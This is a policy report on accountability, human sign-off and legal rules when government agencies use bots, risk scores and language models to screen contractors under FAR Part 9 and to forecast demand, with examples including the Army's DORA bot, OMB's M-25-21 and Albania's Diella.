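# Accountability and human oversight when governments use automated tools to screen vendors and forecast demand

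## How public buyers screen vendors and forecast demand, and what the tools do

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by governments from outside suppliers. It makes up about 13 percent of GDP in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. For most purchases, officials estimate how much the government will need and decide whether the firm in line for the contract is fit to have it. They used to do both with spreadsheets, phone calls and database searches, but now software often does part of the searching, scoring or predicting.

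Automated tools appeal to public buyers largely because there is so much material to review. SAM.gov, the US government's main contracting website, and its companion systems hold more than 110 million contract data records and post over 21,000 new notices a month, according to Technology Transformation Services (2026), a technology office within the General Services Administration (GSA). No official can read more than a small fraction of that. But when a tool contributes to a decision, it is harder to tell who decided, on what grounds, and what a supplier can do about a mistake.

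### One purchase, from estimate to award

Suppose a federal agency that runs hospitals needs disposable gloves. A supply analyst looks at how many boxes the hospitals used in earlier quarters, allows for the flu season, and estimates that they will need 100,000 boxes next quarter. This estimate is the demand forecast, and it affects the budget, the size of the contract, and which firms are big enough to bid.

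Next, the agency plans the purchase and researches the market. It finds out who sells gloves, on what terms, and whether an existing government contract covers them. It then publishes a solicitation, the document that sets out what it wants and how it will choose. Suppliers send offers, and evaluators compare them on price and any other factors listed in the solicitation.

Evaluation identifies the best offer, but the contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign the contract, must also decide whether the firm can deliver. To do this, the officer makes a responsibility determination, a finding that the vendor has the finances, record, integrity and capacity to perform. The officer usually gathers the information once offers are in, and mostly about firms with a real chance of winning. After the award, officials rate the supplier's work as the hospitals use up the gloves.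 The usage figures and ratings become data for the next forecast and the next vendor check.

Public buyers can use software at each of these points. A forecasting model may produce the 100,000 figure. Ukraine's ProZorro purchasing system, one of the OECD's examples, uses machine learning to predict the right product code for each purchase, so that suppliers can find it and analysts can add up spending by category. During evaluation, the US Department of Homeland Security has experimented with using machine learning to find the past performance reviews most relevant to a solicitation. The Army's DORA bot collects database records for the responsibility check. In Brazil, a system called Alice scans bids, contracts and notices for signs of fraud.

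The OECD cites a 2023 study by Guida and colleagues of the AI functions that public procurement platforms offer. It found that 54 percent support planning and other pre-tender work, 31 percent support tendering, 4 percent support the supply phase, and 11 percent cover the whole cycle. These shares describe what vendors sell and don't show how often governments rely on it. The planning category also includes much besides forecasting. The OECD's *Public procurement* overview still lists anticipating market trends under "untapped potential".

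### What the contracting officer has to find

The rules for the US check sit in *Part 9* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal buying. A prospective contractor must:

- have enough money to perform the contract, or be able to get it;
- be able to meet the delivery schedule, given its other commitments;
- have a satisfactory performance record;
- have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics;
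- have the organization, experience, accounting controls and technical skills for the work, or be able to get them;
- have the equipment and facilities, or be able to get them;
- be otherwise qualified and eligible under the law.

A firm must demonstrate its responsibility, and if the officer lacks a "clear indication" of it, the officer must find the firm nonresponsible. A warning from a software tool can therefore harm a firm without proving anything, if it raises a doubt that nobody resolves.

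Part 9 also contains some protections against hasty findings. An officer may not find a firm responsible or nonresponsible solely because it has no relevant performance history. If the integrity records show a problem such as a criminal proceeding or a contract terminated for default, the officer must generally ask the firm for more information. An officer who finds a small business nonresponsible must refer the matter to the Small Business Administration. If it issues a Certificate of Competency, the agency must award the firm the contract.

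### The databases and their changing names

Three databases supply most of the official record. Their names have shifted enough to confuse people who use them every week.

| Name | What it holds | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM.gov (System for Award Management) | Vendor registrations and exclusions, the formal bars on receiving contracts | Name unchanged; GSA operates it |
| FAPIIS (Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System) | Integrity records: legal proceedings, terminations for default, earlier nonresponsibility findings | The public records now sit in SAM.gov under the label "Responsibility/Qualification"; Part 9 still uses the old name |
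| CPARS (Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System) | Officials' reviews of how contractors performed | Name unchanged; the public cannot see the reviews, though a firm can see its own |

FAPIIS records have moved to SAM.gov under a new label, as the SAM.gov help page *Search Responsibility / Qualification* confirms. Agencies still enter the data through a FAPIIS module inside CPARS, but the records shown in SAM.gov leave out the CPARS reviews, as the Department of Energy's *PF 2023-11 FAPIIS Transition to SAM.gov Complete* (2023) explains. GSA's acquisition manual, in *542.1501 General* (2026), names CPARS as the official source for both performance and integrity information. The same integrity records therefore have two names and can be viewed in two places. SAM.gov's *Entity Information* page offers direct connections that let other software retrieve registrations, exclusions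 and integrity records, but it refers users to CPARS for performance reviews. A tool that connects only to SAM.gov will therefore miss those reviews and can return a clean result without checking the firm's performance record.

Together, the three databases cover only part of the determination, mainly performance, integrity and eligibility. Officers have to find much of the evidence on a firm's finances, equipment and spare capacity elsewhere. Part 9 lists other sources, including the firm itself, colleagues who have dealt with it, banks, customers and commercial data services.

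The FAR Council is rewriting the entire regulation under a 2025 executive order. It posted the current Part 9 text as a model on August 21, 2025, according to its notice *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Agencies adopt such text through "deviations", which are instructions to their contracting officers to follow the new wording instead of the codified version, as SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update Deviations and Current Status* explains. Virtually all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council is now turning the models into permanent rules. It has proposed eight of a planned 12, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026), and comments on the Part 9 proposal close on October 19, 2026. Nobody has announced a date for the final version.

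The FAR overhaul leaves most of the main provisions where they were. Responsibility stays in Part 9, with the seven standards at 9.104-1, and protests (formal challenges by suppliers) stay in Part 33. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, by the law firm Schwabe, reports that market research moves from Part 10 to Part 7. It also describes another proposed change, under which SAM.gov would keep only the certifications that describe the company as a whole. Those that depend on the particular purchase would move into each solicitation, so screening software that looks for all of them in SAM.gov would miss some.

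The Part 9 proposal would change more than numbering. Under the current text, officers presume a firm nonresponsible if it is or has recently been "deficient" in performance, unless the cause was outside its control or it has taken corrective action. Wiley reports that the proposal would restore the word "seriously" before "deficient", along with a list of factors to weigh, such as how many contracts were involved and how bad the failures were. A tool that flags a firm for any poor review fits the current wording fairly well but would fit the proposed wording badly.

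### Four kinds of tool, and how each goes wrong

People often call all of this "AI", which hides the differences that matter when something goes wrong.

Robotic process automation (RPA) repeats fixed steps, such as opening SAM.gov, entering the vendor's identifier, and copying the result into a form. It makes no judgments, so its errors occur in retrieving data. It may match the wrong company, or log a page that failed to load as a clean result. It may also accurately copy an outdated record. Agencies have three business days to enter a new exclusion in SAM.gov and generally five to update one they have modified or rescinded. Under Part 9, officers check the exclusions after offers arrive and again immediately before award, but a suspension issued the previous day may not be listed yet.

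A bot that copies exclusion records accurately can also mislead officers by reducing them to yes or no. The Department of Energy (2022) lists four types of exclusion record, including "Prohibition/Restriction" and "Voluntary", and officers need more detail than a yes or no provides. For example, if the Secretary of Defense lists a university for keeping military recruiters off campus, the resulting ban does not cover purchases of commercial products or small purchases below a set dollar threshold. "Active exclusion: yes" would be true, but it would wrongly suggest that the university is ineligible for those purchases.

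Some supplier risk scores come from formulas that turn records into a number. A person chooses the inputs and weights, and the software calculates the score. Anyone with the formula can repeat the arithmetic, so the errors that are harder to spot tend to be in the choice of inputs and weights. For example, one bad contract can lead to both a poor review and a termination, and the formula may count it twice. Missing data is a worse problem. If a new firm with no reviews scores zero for performance, the formula has treated a lack of evidence as bad evidence, and Part 9 forbids an officer from rejecting the firm on that score alone.

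Statistical models derive their weights from past cases rather than from a person's choice. Demand forecasts often use such models, and so do systems that predict corruption or collusion. A model's overall error rate is little help in judging whether it is right about a particular case. In a Hungarian study that the OECD reports, Katona and Fazekas (2024) analysed 119,000 government tenders from 2011 to 2020 and found that adding the text of the tenders raised their model's accuracy from 77 to 82 percent. At 82 percent, the model still gets nearly one tender in five wrong. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are false positives (sound cases wrongly flagged) and how many are false negatives (unsound cases wrongly passed), which harm different people. A model can also fail because conditions have changed since its data were collected, as a forecast of glove demand would in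 the first month of an epidemic.

The Homeland Security project can make an error that is harder to notice. CPARS held over a million records on more than 60,000 vendors when the department described the problem, in a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review. That is an average of roughly 17 records per vendor, with far more for the big firms, and the department thought it impractical for staff to read them all. A model that picks out the relevant records would be a real help. But if it ranks an important review too low, the evaluator never opens that review and sees nothing on the screen to indicate that anything is missing.

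A buyer might use a language model, the text-generating software behind chatbots, to condense twenty performance reviews into a paragraph or to assess whether they give cause for concern. Chile's purchasing agency uses language models to look for irregularities in procurement data. A summary can include a contract termination that never happened, omit the fact that an agency later withdrew a real one, or merge two firms with similar names. If the prompt asks for an assessment, the model will produce a phrase like "moderate risk" even if no one has defined the term. To check the summary properly, the buyer has to go back to the reviews, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

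Real products combine these methods. A bot may fetch the records, a formula may score them, and a language model may write the paragraph that the officer reads. An error in matching records at the start can then look like a finding. All of these methods depend on the data officials entered. According to The Regulatory Review's essay, the accuracy of government databases depends on civil servants entering the information at all and entering it correctly. Human reviewers work from the same flawed records, but automation can spread a mistake beyond a single file, because a badly written rule repeats the error in every file it processes until someone notices.

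### Why a bad flag and a bad forecast need different remedies

When software helps shape a purchasing decision, accountability means that a named official answers for the decision and can give reasons for it, that a record lets someone else reconstruct what happened, and that there is a remedy if the decision was wrong.

Vendor screening already has much of this in place. Suppose the glove supplier loses the award because a tool confused it with an excluded firm. The contracting officer has to sign a determination of nonresponsibility that states the grounds, and the supporting documents go into the contract file. The supplier knows it has lost and has money at stake. It can protest to the agency, to the Government Accountability Office (the audit arm of Congress) or to the Court of Federal Claims. Software can weaken these safeguards because an officer may sign grounds that he or she never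 really examined, but the supplier still has good reason to question them.

Wrongly approving a firm gets much less scrutiny than wrongly rejecting one. Under Part 9, the officer's signature on the contract counts as the finding that the firm is responsible. The file must hold supporting documents, but the officer doesn't have to write out reasons, as they would for a rejection. If the tool missed an exclusion, a losing bidder might find out and object. Otherwise the error comes to light when the firm fails to deliver the gloves.

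When a forecast is wrong, there is often nobody to object. If the forecast is 100,000 boxes of gloves and the hospitals need 120,000, nurses ration gloves or the agency pays a premium for an emergency order. If the hospitals need only 80,000, the surplus sits in a warehouse until it expires. The harm is as real as the harm from a wrong flag, but it falls on patients and taxpayers, few of whom will ever know that a forecast existed. A supplier that hired staff for orders that never came may have a grievance, though a narrower one than the public's.

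Part 9 has no equivalent of the signed determination for demand forecasts, so the agency has to set up the four elements itself. Someone has to be responsible for the forecast. Its assumptions, and any changes people make to it, have to be recorded before the results come in, because people tend to remember having had doubts once they know the outcome. The remedy also differs, since it can seldom compensate anyone. It consists mostly of comparing the forecast with what the hospitals used and giving someone the authority to change the next order.

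## Deciding what the tool may do and which official answers for it

An agency has to decide how much of the work a tool will do before it can name the official who answers for the tool. The same software can fetch a record for an officer to read, or remove a supplier from the list before any officer has seen the firm's name. Agencies can make this choice without noticing, for example by leaving a default setting in place.

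### How far the tool may go

A tool that only fetches collects the glove supplier's registration, exclusions and performance reviews for the contracting officer to read. A tool that flags also marks items such as a contract terminated for default, but the officer decides what the termination means. A tool that recommends proposes an answer, such as "responsible" or "order 100,000 boxes", for an official to accept or reject. A tool with more autonomy decides by default, placing the order or dropping the firm from the list unless somebody intervenes in time.

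When a tool only fetches information, nothing happens until an officer acts, but when its decisions take effect unless an officer stops them, an officer who does nothing has approved the result. Flagging can also amount to deciding. If officers read only the flagged files, the tool has in effect cleared all the others, regardless of how the agency's policy describes its role.

The case for checking each output depends on the stakes, on whether the agency can undo a mistake, and on how many outputs there are. A rough formula helps. A check is worth making when

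p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer would notice, L is the loss from an error that nobody corrects, and c is the cost of the check.

In a hypothetical example, an agency places 10,000 small orders a month. Reviewing each one takes ten minutes of staff time, at $60 an hour, so each review costs $10 and the month's reviews take about 1,670 hours, the work of roughly ten people. If one order in a hundred is wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each error costs $100, the average review saves 50 cents. For a responsibility determination where replacing a failed supplier would cost $50,000, the average review saves $250 at the same error and detection rates, which would pay for about four hours of an officer's time.

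A mistake causes a greater loss when it is hard to reverse. An order that the agency can cancel tomorrow does little harm, but a contract wrongly denied to a firm is hard to give back once the winner has started work. The agency also has to count other people's losses. When it wrongly rejects a sound supplier, it buys from the next bidder and may hardly notice, while the rejected firm bears most of the loss, so an agency that counts only its own losses will be too willing to let software reject suppliers.

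The formula treats each error as separate, but one bad rule can put the same mistake in all 10,000 orders. An agency that stops checking individual orders still needs someone to test the rules before they go live, check a sample of the results, and halt the system when the sample looks wrong.

An agency can also let a tool act alone on some results but not others. For example, it might let a file move forward automatically when the exclusions search finds no match, but send every match to a person. This protects suppliers from mistaken rejection. It does less to protect the public from unsound suppliers, because no one complains about a missed match at the time. Someone therefore also needs to check a sample of the files where the search found no match.

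### Small orders that software places by itself

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys spare parts, food, fuel and other supplies for the US military, lets software place some orders without a buyer looking at each one. DLA posts requests for quotes on an online bid board called DIBBS. Suppliers enter their prices and delivery times, and for purchases that qualify, the software compares the quotes and issues the order. DLA publishes the terms in advance in a master solicitation for automated simplified acquisitions. If a supplier wants to change those terms, for instance by offering a different part, the quote falls outside the automated process and a buyer has to consider it.

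Several features of these purchases make this workable. The parts usually have stock numbers and settled specifications, so the software doesn't have to evaluate competing designs. Many are repeat purchases, so the agency has earlier prices to compare. The orders are also fairly easy to undo. Under the long-standing federal rules for simplified purchases, the government's purchase order is the offer, not the supplier's quote, and the government can withdraw it until the supplier accepts in writing or by starting the work.

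Price is a poor guide to how much a part matters. A $40 seal can ground an aircraft if it fails. If an agency limits automated orders only by dollar value, the limit will let through some cheap parts that safety depends on, so the agency also needs a list of items that always go to a person.

People still make decisions in a system like this, but they make them in advance, by setting the price limits, eligible items and tests for a valid quote that determine thousands of purchases. If an order is wrong because the rule was wrong, the person who approved the rule should answer for it, rather than a buyer who never saw the order.

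DLA's plans for newer kinds of AI give the software less freedom than this. In *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation*, Collins (2026) reports that Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, described AI mainly as a way to bring scattered data together so that procurement staff spend less time gathering it. Roberts also mentioned exploring a "digital employee", an AI assistant for daily tasks. A more advanced tool need not have more freedom. Simple rules can safely place an order for a standard bolt, while a language model that writes fluent supplier assessments may be fit only to retrieve information and flag possible problems.

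### Keeping the signature while handing over the score

A common proposal is to let software do the scoring while named people remain responsible for approval. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a theory of when this split makes sense. They distinguish where the work is done from where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit, and argue that an organisation can move the work without moving the rest.

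In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, what an organisation can hand over depends on how much effort it takes to verify that an output is correct and defensible, and on whether responsibility for the output can pass to someone else. A separate tool can do the whole task if verification takes little effort and responsibility can move. Otherwise, the organisation keeps control of the evidence and the review. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and Hydari and Muzaffar expect organisations to divide those jobs.

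Vendor screening divides fairly well along these lines. Anyone can check in a minute whether a bot matched the right identifier in SAM.gov. A decision that a firm's integrity record is satisfactory takes much longer to verify, and the law assigns that decision to the contracting officer. But the theory is about where organisations will keep control, and Hydari and Muzaffar support it with illustrations rather than measurements. It doesn't establish that an official who keeps the authority to sign will exercise real judgment.

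Suppose two glove suppliers each score 58 out of 100, and the agency normally rejects firms below 60. One is a new company that the formula gave zero for performance because it has no reviews. The other had a contract terminated for default last year. Part 9 protects the new company from rejection based solely on its lack of reviews, and generally gives the other firm a chance to explain. An officer who sees only the scores can't tell which rule applies to which firm. The officer still has the authority to sign and will still take the blame, but lacks the facts needed to decide.

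The best defence of the split is that senior officials have always relied on other people's work. In a large competition, the source selection authority (the official who chooses the winner) may not read every page of every bid. Part 15 of the codified FAR, which covers negotiated purchases, lets this official use reports and analyses prepared by others, as long as the decision is the official's own independent judgment. By this reasoning, if a report from a panel of evaluators is acceptable, one from a machine should be too.

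An official can ask evaluators to explain the reasons in their report. If a published formula produced a score, the official can at least trace it to the records that lowered it. A language model will also give reasons if asked, but they may not be the reasons for its earlier answer, so the official has to go back to the bids. The legal dispute between TRAX International and the Army is partly about this problem, because TRAX claims that the deciding official adopted an evaluation report that no one had checked for AI errors.

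The Court of Federal Claims applies a related test when it reviews an award. The agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a Supreme Court phrase that an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog applies to contract awards. An official who has seen only a score will struggle to state the facts behind the choice. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, argues in Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) that agencies now have to prove that a human "meaningfully reviewed and stood behind" the AI's output, and that a poorly documented review will look arbitrary.

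The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score could be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That law protects individuals, so a company that loses a tender can't rely on it. But the reasoning also applies to vendor screening, because whoever designed the score has made most of the decision if approval nearly always follows it.

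A promise that people will make the final judgments can therefore be true and still provide little oversight. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) discusses a US Special Operations Command solicitation that let AI summarise bids and highlight their strengths and weaknesses. The command reserved the final judgments for government personnel, but it also stated that it would not save the report data the tool generated. If the highlights guide what evaluators read, they also shape the evaluators' judgments. Without the saved output, evaluators can't easily show later that they looked beyond the highlights.

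An agency can leave scoring to software only if the person who signs off can open the records behind the score, see what lowered it, and freely disagree with it. Otherwise, the agency should acknowledge that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards it would use for any other automated decision.

Hydari and Muzaffar also use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when decision rules move out of managed systems and into informal instructions to an AI agent. A buyer might type, "Rank these suppliers and put anyone with a recent dispute at the bottom." That is a purchasing rule, but nobody owns it, has tested it, or has recorded which version was in use on a given day. Another buyer may have written a different one. An agency has to find these instructions before it can establish who answers for its screening rules.

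### When US policy treats a tool as "high-impact"

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the main US policy on federal agencies' use of AI, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. It covers their use of AI generally, not just in procurement, and exempts national security systems.

OMB reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on organisations as well as people, including their access to important government resources and services.

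For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices. Before using the tool, they must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its likely harms. During use, they must monitor its performance, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight suited to the risk. They must also give people affected by the tool a way to seek review or appeal, and consult users and the public. OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place. An agency that can't comply is supposed to stop using the tool.

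An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track the waivers and report them to OMB. A limited pilot can also proceed without the full set of practices if the officer certifies and tracks it.

OMB does not list vendor screening or bid evaluation among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, so each agency must decide whether they meet the general definition. There is a good argument that they do, because a firm loses a contract when it is found nonresponsible and can lose one because of its technical score. An agency can answer that a contract is a sale to the government, not a government service, or that the tool was only one input among several. The second answer is a problem because it lets an agency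 avoid the requirement for real human oversight simply by asserting that humans make the decision.

Few civilian agencies report AI for bid evaluation as high-impact, according to David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, in Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026). He concludes that agencies either haven't adopted the minimum practices or haven't disclosed them. Or some agencies may have decided that their tools fall below the threshold. An outsider can't easily tell which is true. The Defense Department says it has used AI to help with some recent bid evaluations, Defense One reports, but OMB does not require the department to list its individual uses in the public inventory that other agencies publish.

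The memo also doesn't cover systems that follow only rules written by people, such as a bot that copies exclusion records, because OMB's definition of AI excludes them, along with robotic process automation generally. A risk score is therefore excluded if an official chose its weights by hand but covered if a statistical model learned them, even when the two scores are identical and do the supplier the same harm. An agency that wants to protect suppliers consistently will have to apply similar safeguards to both, though OMB requires them only for the statistical model.

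### The missing rule on bid evaluation

Only a contracting officer with the proper authority can sign a government contract, and under the codified FAR, agencies may not let contractors award contracts or decide what the government will buy. But these rules date from a time when the alternative to an official was another person, and they don't specify how much software may do. Federal News Network found that no specific acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI during bid evaluation.

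Without such a rule, supporters and critics of AI can both point to reasonable-sounding uses. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) suggests that tools may help evaluators organise bids, compare them with the solicitation, summarise technical approaches and flag inconsistencies. It also cautions that source selection "is not a document processing exercise". Summarising a technical approach partly involves evaluating it, because whoever writes the summary has to choose what matters. Checking whether a bid contains a required form is much safer to delegate to a tool.

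In October 2026, industry representatives and lawyers urged the FAR Council to set standards for AI, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, had told the same outlet in August that agencies should disclose in their solicitations whether and where they will use AI, and should explain what people did to validate its recommendations. He distinguished AI that checks whether a bid is complete from AI that evaluates its merits, because bidders may want to respond differently.

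The Council has an opportunity because it is already rewriting the whole regulation. The September 2026 proposals include Parts 9 and 15, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The Council has not publicly replied to the October appeal.

A detailed rule about today's language models could soon be out of date, because the tools change faster than the FAR. Such a rule may also be less necessary because agencies must still evaluate bids rationally and as the solicitation promised, whatever tools they use. But a supplier can't argue that an agency broke that duty by using a tool if it doesn't know that the agency used one. Salient CRGT, a contractor, alleged that a Defense Department agency had relied on AI instead of human evaluators, and GAO dismissed the allegation in January 2026. Burr & Forman write that the company abandoned the argument, apparently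 because it lacked the information to support it. A short rule requiring agencies to disclose their use of these tools would deal with this problem and would not need rewriting for every new model.

Agencies also have to account for tools they never approved. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may be using generative AI unofficially to summarise bids, draft findings or suggest weaknesses, which it calls "shadow AI". The article doesn't measure how common the practice is, but an agency without a policy can't assume its evaluators aren't using AI. Agencies' instructions to evaluators should list which AI tools they may use and for which tasks, and require them to record that use.

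Two other recent US policies regulate different things and don't fill the gap. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the General Services Administration has issued a contract clause for AI that the government buys, effective October 19, 2026. If an agency bought a screening tool built on a language model, the clause would let the government test the model and suspend its use at any time, but it doesn't cover which decisions the agency should give the tool. The Commerce Department (2026) has published model wording for solicitations about bids that suppliers write with AI, which concerns the seller's software and not the buyer's.

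### Europe, Britain and Albania

The European Union's AI Act regulates tools by their purpose. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, and access to essential services and benefits. Screening companies for public contracts isn't on the list. The entries on credit scoring and public benefits concern individuals, so they don't cover an ordinary check on a corporate supplier. A tool could still fall under another entry if, for example, the police used it to assess whether a company director was likely to commit a crime.

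In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027. The delay doesn't affect most supplier screening, which the duties would not have covered anyway. A sole trader has a little more protection than a company under EU data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

Britain relies more on public disclosure. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect. The record names the tool's owner and describes what the tool does, how people review its output, and how someone can appeal. Departments must consider effects on organisations as well as individuals, so a supplier risk score seems to qualify.

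"Significantly influences" is a lower threshold than the US test of "principal basis". A tool that only flags suppliers might need a record in Britain without counting as high-impact in the United States. But the British requirement is government policy rather than a statute, and a published record doesn't limit what the tool may do. It mainly gives suppliers and journalists a starting point for questions.

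Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption, but the government did not say at the time who would oversee it.

The legal arrangement was more ordinary than the announcement made it sound. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for it politically. Under Albanian procurement law, the public body that runs a tender also concludes the contract, and the decree did not transfer that power to software. Calling the system a minister therefore does little to settle who is accountable. A losing bidder needs to know what the system did in the tender and which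 official could have overruled it.

### Dividing the work for one screening tool and one forecast

The hospital agency from the glove example could divide the duties as follows. The job titles will vary, but each duty needs a named person or office.

| | Vendor screening tool | Glove demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool may do | Fetch records and flag possible problems; it may not reject a firm | Recommend a quantity for the next quarter |
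| Owner | The head of procurement systems, who approves the data sources and matching rules and can switch the tool off | The supply chain director, who approves the method and data and can return the agency to manual forecasts |
| User | A contract specialist, who runs the search and confirms that each record belongs to the right firm | A supply analyst, who runs the model and records any adjustment for events it doesn't know about |
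| Approver | The contracting officer, who reads the records behind any flag and signs the determination | The hospital supply manager, who approves the quantity and answers for it |
| Auditor | An internal audit team, which repeats a sample of searches by hand, including some that came back clean | An internal audit team, which compares the forecasts and the approved orders with the gloves used |

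The tool's owner and the contracting officer answer for different mistakes. If the tool wrongly matches the glove supplier to an excluded firm because its rule ignores company identifiers, the owner has to fix the rule and find the other suppliers it affected. The officer has to answer for signing the rejection without noticing that the record belonged to another company. Both need to be held responsible so that the rule gets fixed and the officer's signature doesn't become a formality.

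The contracting officer buys the gloves but does not approve the forecast, because he or she is not in a position to know how many the wards will need. If the model recommends 100,000 boxes and the supply manager orders 120,000 because a new clinic is opening, the manager answers for the extra 20,000. If the model's figure was too low because it left out a hospital, the supply chain director answers for the error.

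A company that supplies the software can owe the agency accurate documentation and prompt repairs, but it can't take over any of the approvals. In a small agency, one person may have to be both owner and user. The auditor should still be someone else, preferably someone who doesn't report to the owner, because few people are good at finding faults in a system they chose.

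## Running an automated vendor responsibility check

Much of a responsibility check is searching and copying. A contract specialist opens two or three government websites, types in the vendor's identifier, saves the pages and retypes the results into a memo. Several US agencies began using bots for this work around 2019. The best documented is the Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant, or DORA. About 8,000 contracting staff used it, according to *Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) Bot*, a summary by the Federal Acquisition Institute, which trains federal contracting staff.

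### The Army's DORA bot, step by step

A technician builds a bot like DORA by recording what a person would do on each website, down to the mouse clicks, as Chirico and Burchill (2020), in *Innovation through technology*, explain. Route Fifty's *How the Army’s DORA bot cuts manual work for contracting professionals* describes how DORA worked in late 2020:

1. A contracting official emails the bot, with the vendor's nine-digit DUNS number (the federal identifier for companies at the time) in the subject line.
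2. The bot enters the number in SAM.gov and FAPIIS and looks for a registration and any active exclusions.
3. It takes screenshots of what it finds.
4. It fills in a standard Defense Department memo based on the responsibility standards in FAR 9.104. It ticks the boxes that apply and raises a flag if it finds an exclusion, a tax deficiency or another major reason to look further.
5. It emails the results to the official, usually within five minutes.
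6. The official reads them, gathers whatever else the decision needs, and determines whether the vendor is responsible.

Elizabeth Chirico, who led the team behind DORA, told Route Fifty that the determination is "still firmly a contracting officer's responsibility" and that the bot only fills in information beforehand. That fairly describes most of the steps, but the bot also ticks a box on the memo, and a ticked box looks like a finding. Someone who opens the file a year later may not be able to tell whether a person or the bot ticked it.

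The two databases hold little information on finances or capacity and no CPARS reviews, so they can support only some of the boxes. Even if the memo looks complete, the officer has to find evidence for the other boxes elsewhere.

Chirico and Burchill list three points in a purchase when Army staff may run the check: during market research, when the team narrows the field to the strongest proposals, and at the final award. The last check is meant to catch any suspension or violation that has happened since the previous one.

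The Army must have changed some of these steps since 2020, because the government has replaced DUNS numbers and closed the separate FAPIIS website. DORA is still in use. Jewell (2026), in *AI in Contracting*, cites it as an automation Army contracting staff already have, and adds that the contracting officer still makes the determination.

### What "shall use" requires

The Army's supplement to the FAR, in *5109.103 Policy*, requires Army officials to use the DORA bot "to assist them to determine prospective contractor responsibility or non-responsibility."

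This requires an official to run the bot, even one who would rather search the websites by hand. Because the bot's role is to "assist," the officer can still find a flagged firm responsible, or reject a firm that DORA did not flag, if the evidence supports the decision. Even after a clean report, the officer still has to consider the Part 9 standards that the bot can't check.

The rule is one sentence plus a pointer to instructions for using the bot, and it contains no exception for when DORA is down or returns a plainly wrong result. In either case, the sensible course is to keep the failed result, search by hand, and note why. The duty to award only to responsible firms comes from the FAR and applies whether or not the bot is working.

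Requiring everyone to use one tool makes the files look alike, so a reviewer knows where to find each search. It also means that a fault in DORA can affect every Army contracting office.

### The IRS, Labor, Energy, NIST and GSA bots

The Army modelled DORA on a bot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, according to Route Fifty's *IRS deploys bots to streamline procurement processes*. Supply Chain Dive described the IRS bot shortly before its launch. The departments of Labor and Energy both put their own bots into full use in October 2020, according to the Federal Acquisition Institute's *DOL Contractor Responsibility Bot* and *Commercial Office the Shelf (COTS) Contractor Responsibility Bot*.

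The most detailed account of any of these tools is *Vendor Responsibility Determination Bot* (Saeed, 2021), a design document for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. It describes what NIST planned to build, which may differ from what it ended up running. GSA has a newer bot, CODY. *CIW Form Filler*, a set of fact sheets on GSA's automations, outlines CODY's functions, and *Introducing CODY, GSA's AI Procurement Automation Tool* (Hagan, 2025) lists CODY's sources.

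| Bot | Where it searches | What a person must add | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army (DORA) | SAM.gov and FAPIIS | Evidence on finances, capacity and past performance; a judgment on each flag | The contracting officer |
| IRS | Several public databases, which the published accounts don't name | A review of the compiled report | Staff sign off on each report |
| Labor | SAM.gov and FAPIIS | A past performance review and an assessment of the collected data | The contracting officer |
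| Energy | SAM.gov and FAPIIS | Not stated | Not stated; the FAR gives the decision to the contracting officer |
| NIST (2021 design) | SAM.gov, FAPIIS (including its page on corporate relationships) and the Small Business Administration's vendor search | The determination itself; the user also saves the documents to the contract file | Not stated; again the contracting officer under the FAR |
| GSA (CODY) | SAM.gov, the Small Business Administration's vendor search, and two databases of federal spending and contracts | A review of the checklist or draft memo | Not stated; again the contracting officer under the FAR |

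These bots differ most in how much of the paperwork they write. NIST's design returns a bundle of documents and leaves the conclusions to the user. Labor's bot fills in the two forms that its officers use, and CODY can draft a responsibility memo. A draft saves more time, but it also makes it easier for an officer to sign without opening the source documents.

Under Labor's arrangement, the officer completes a past performance review before signing, which is useful because part of the determination has to come from a person.

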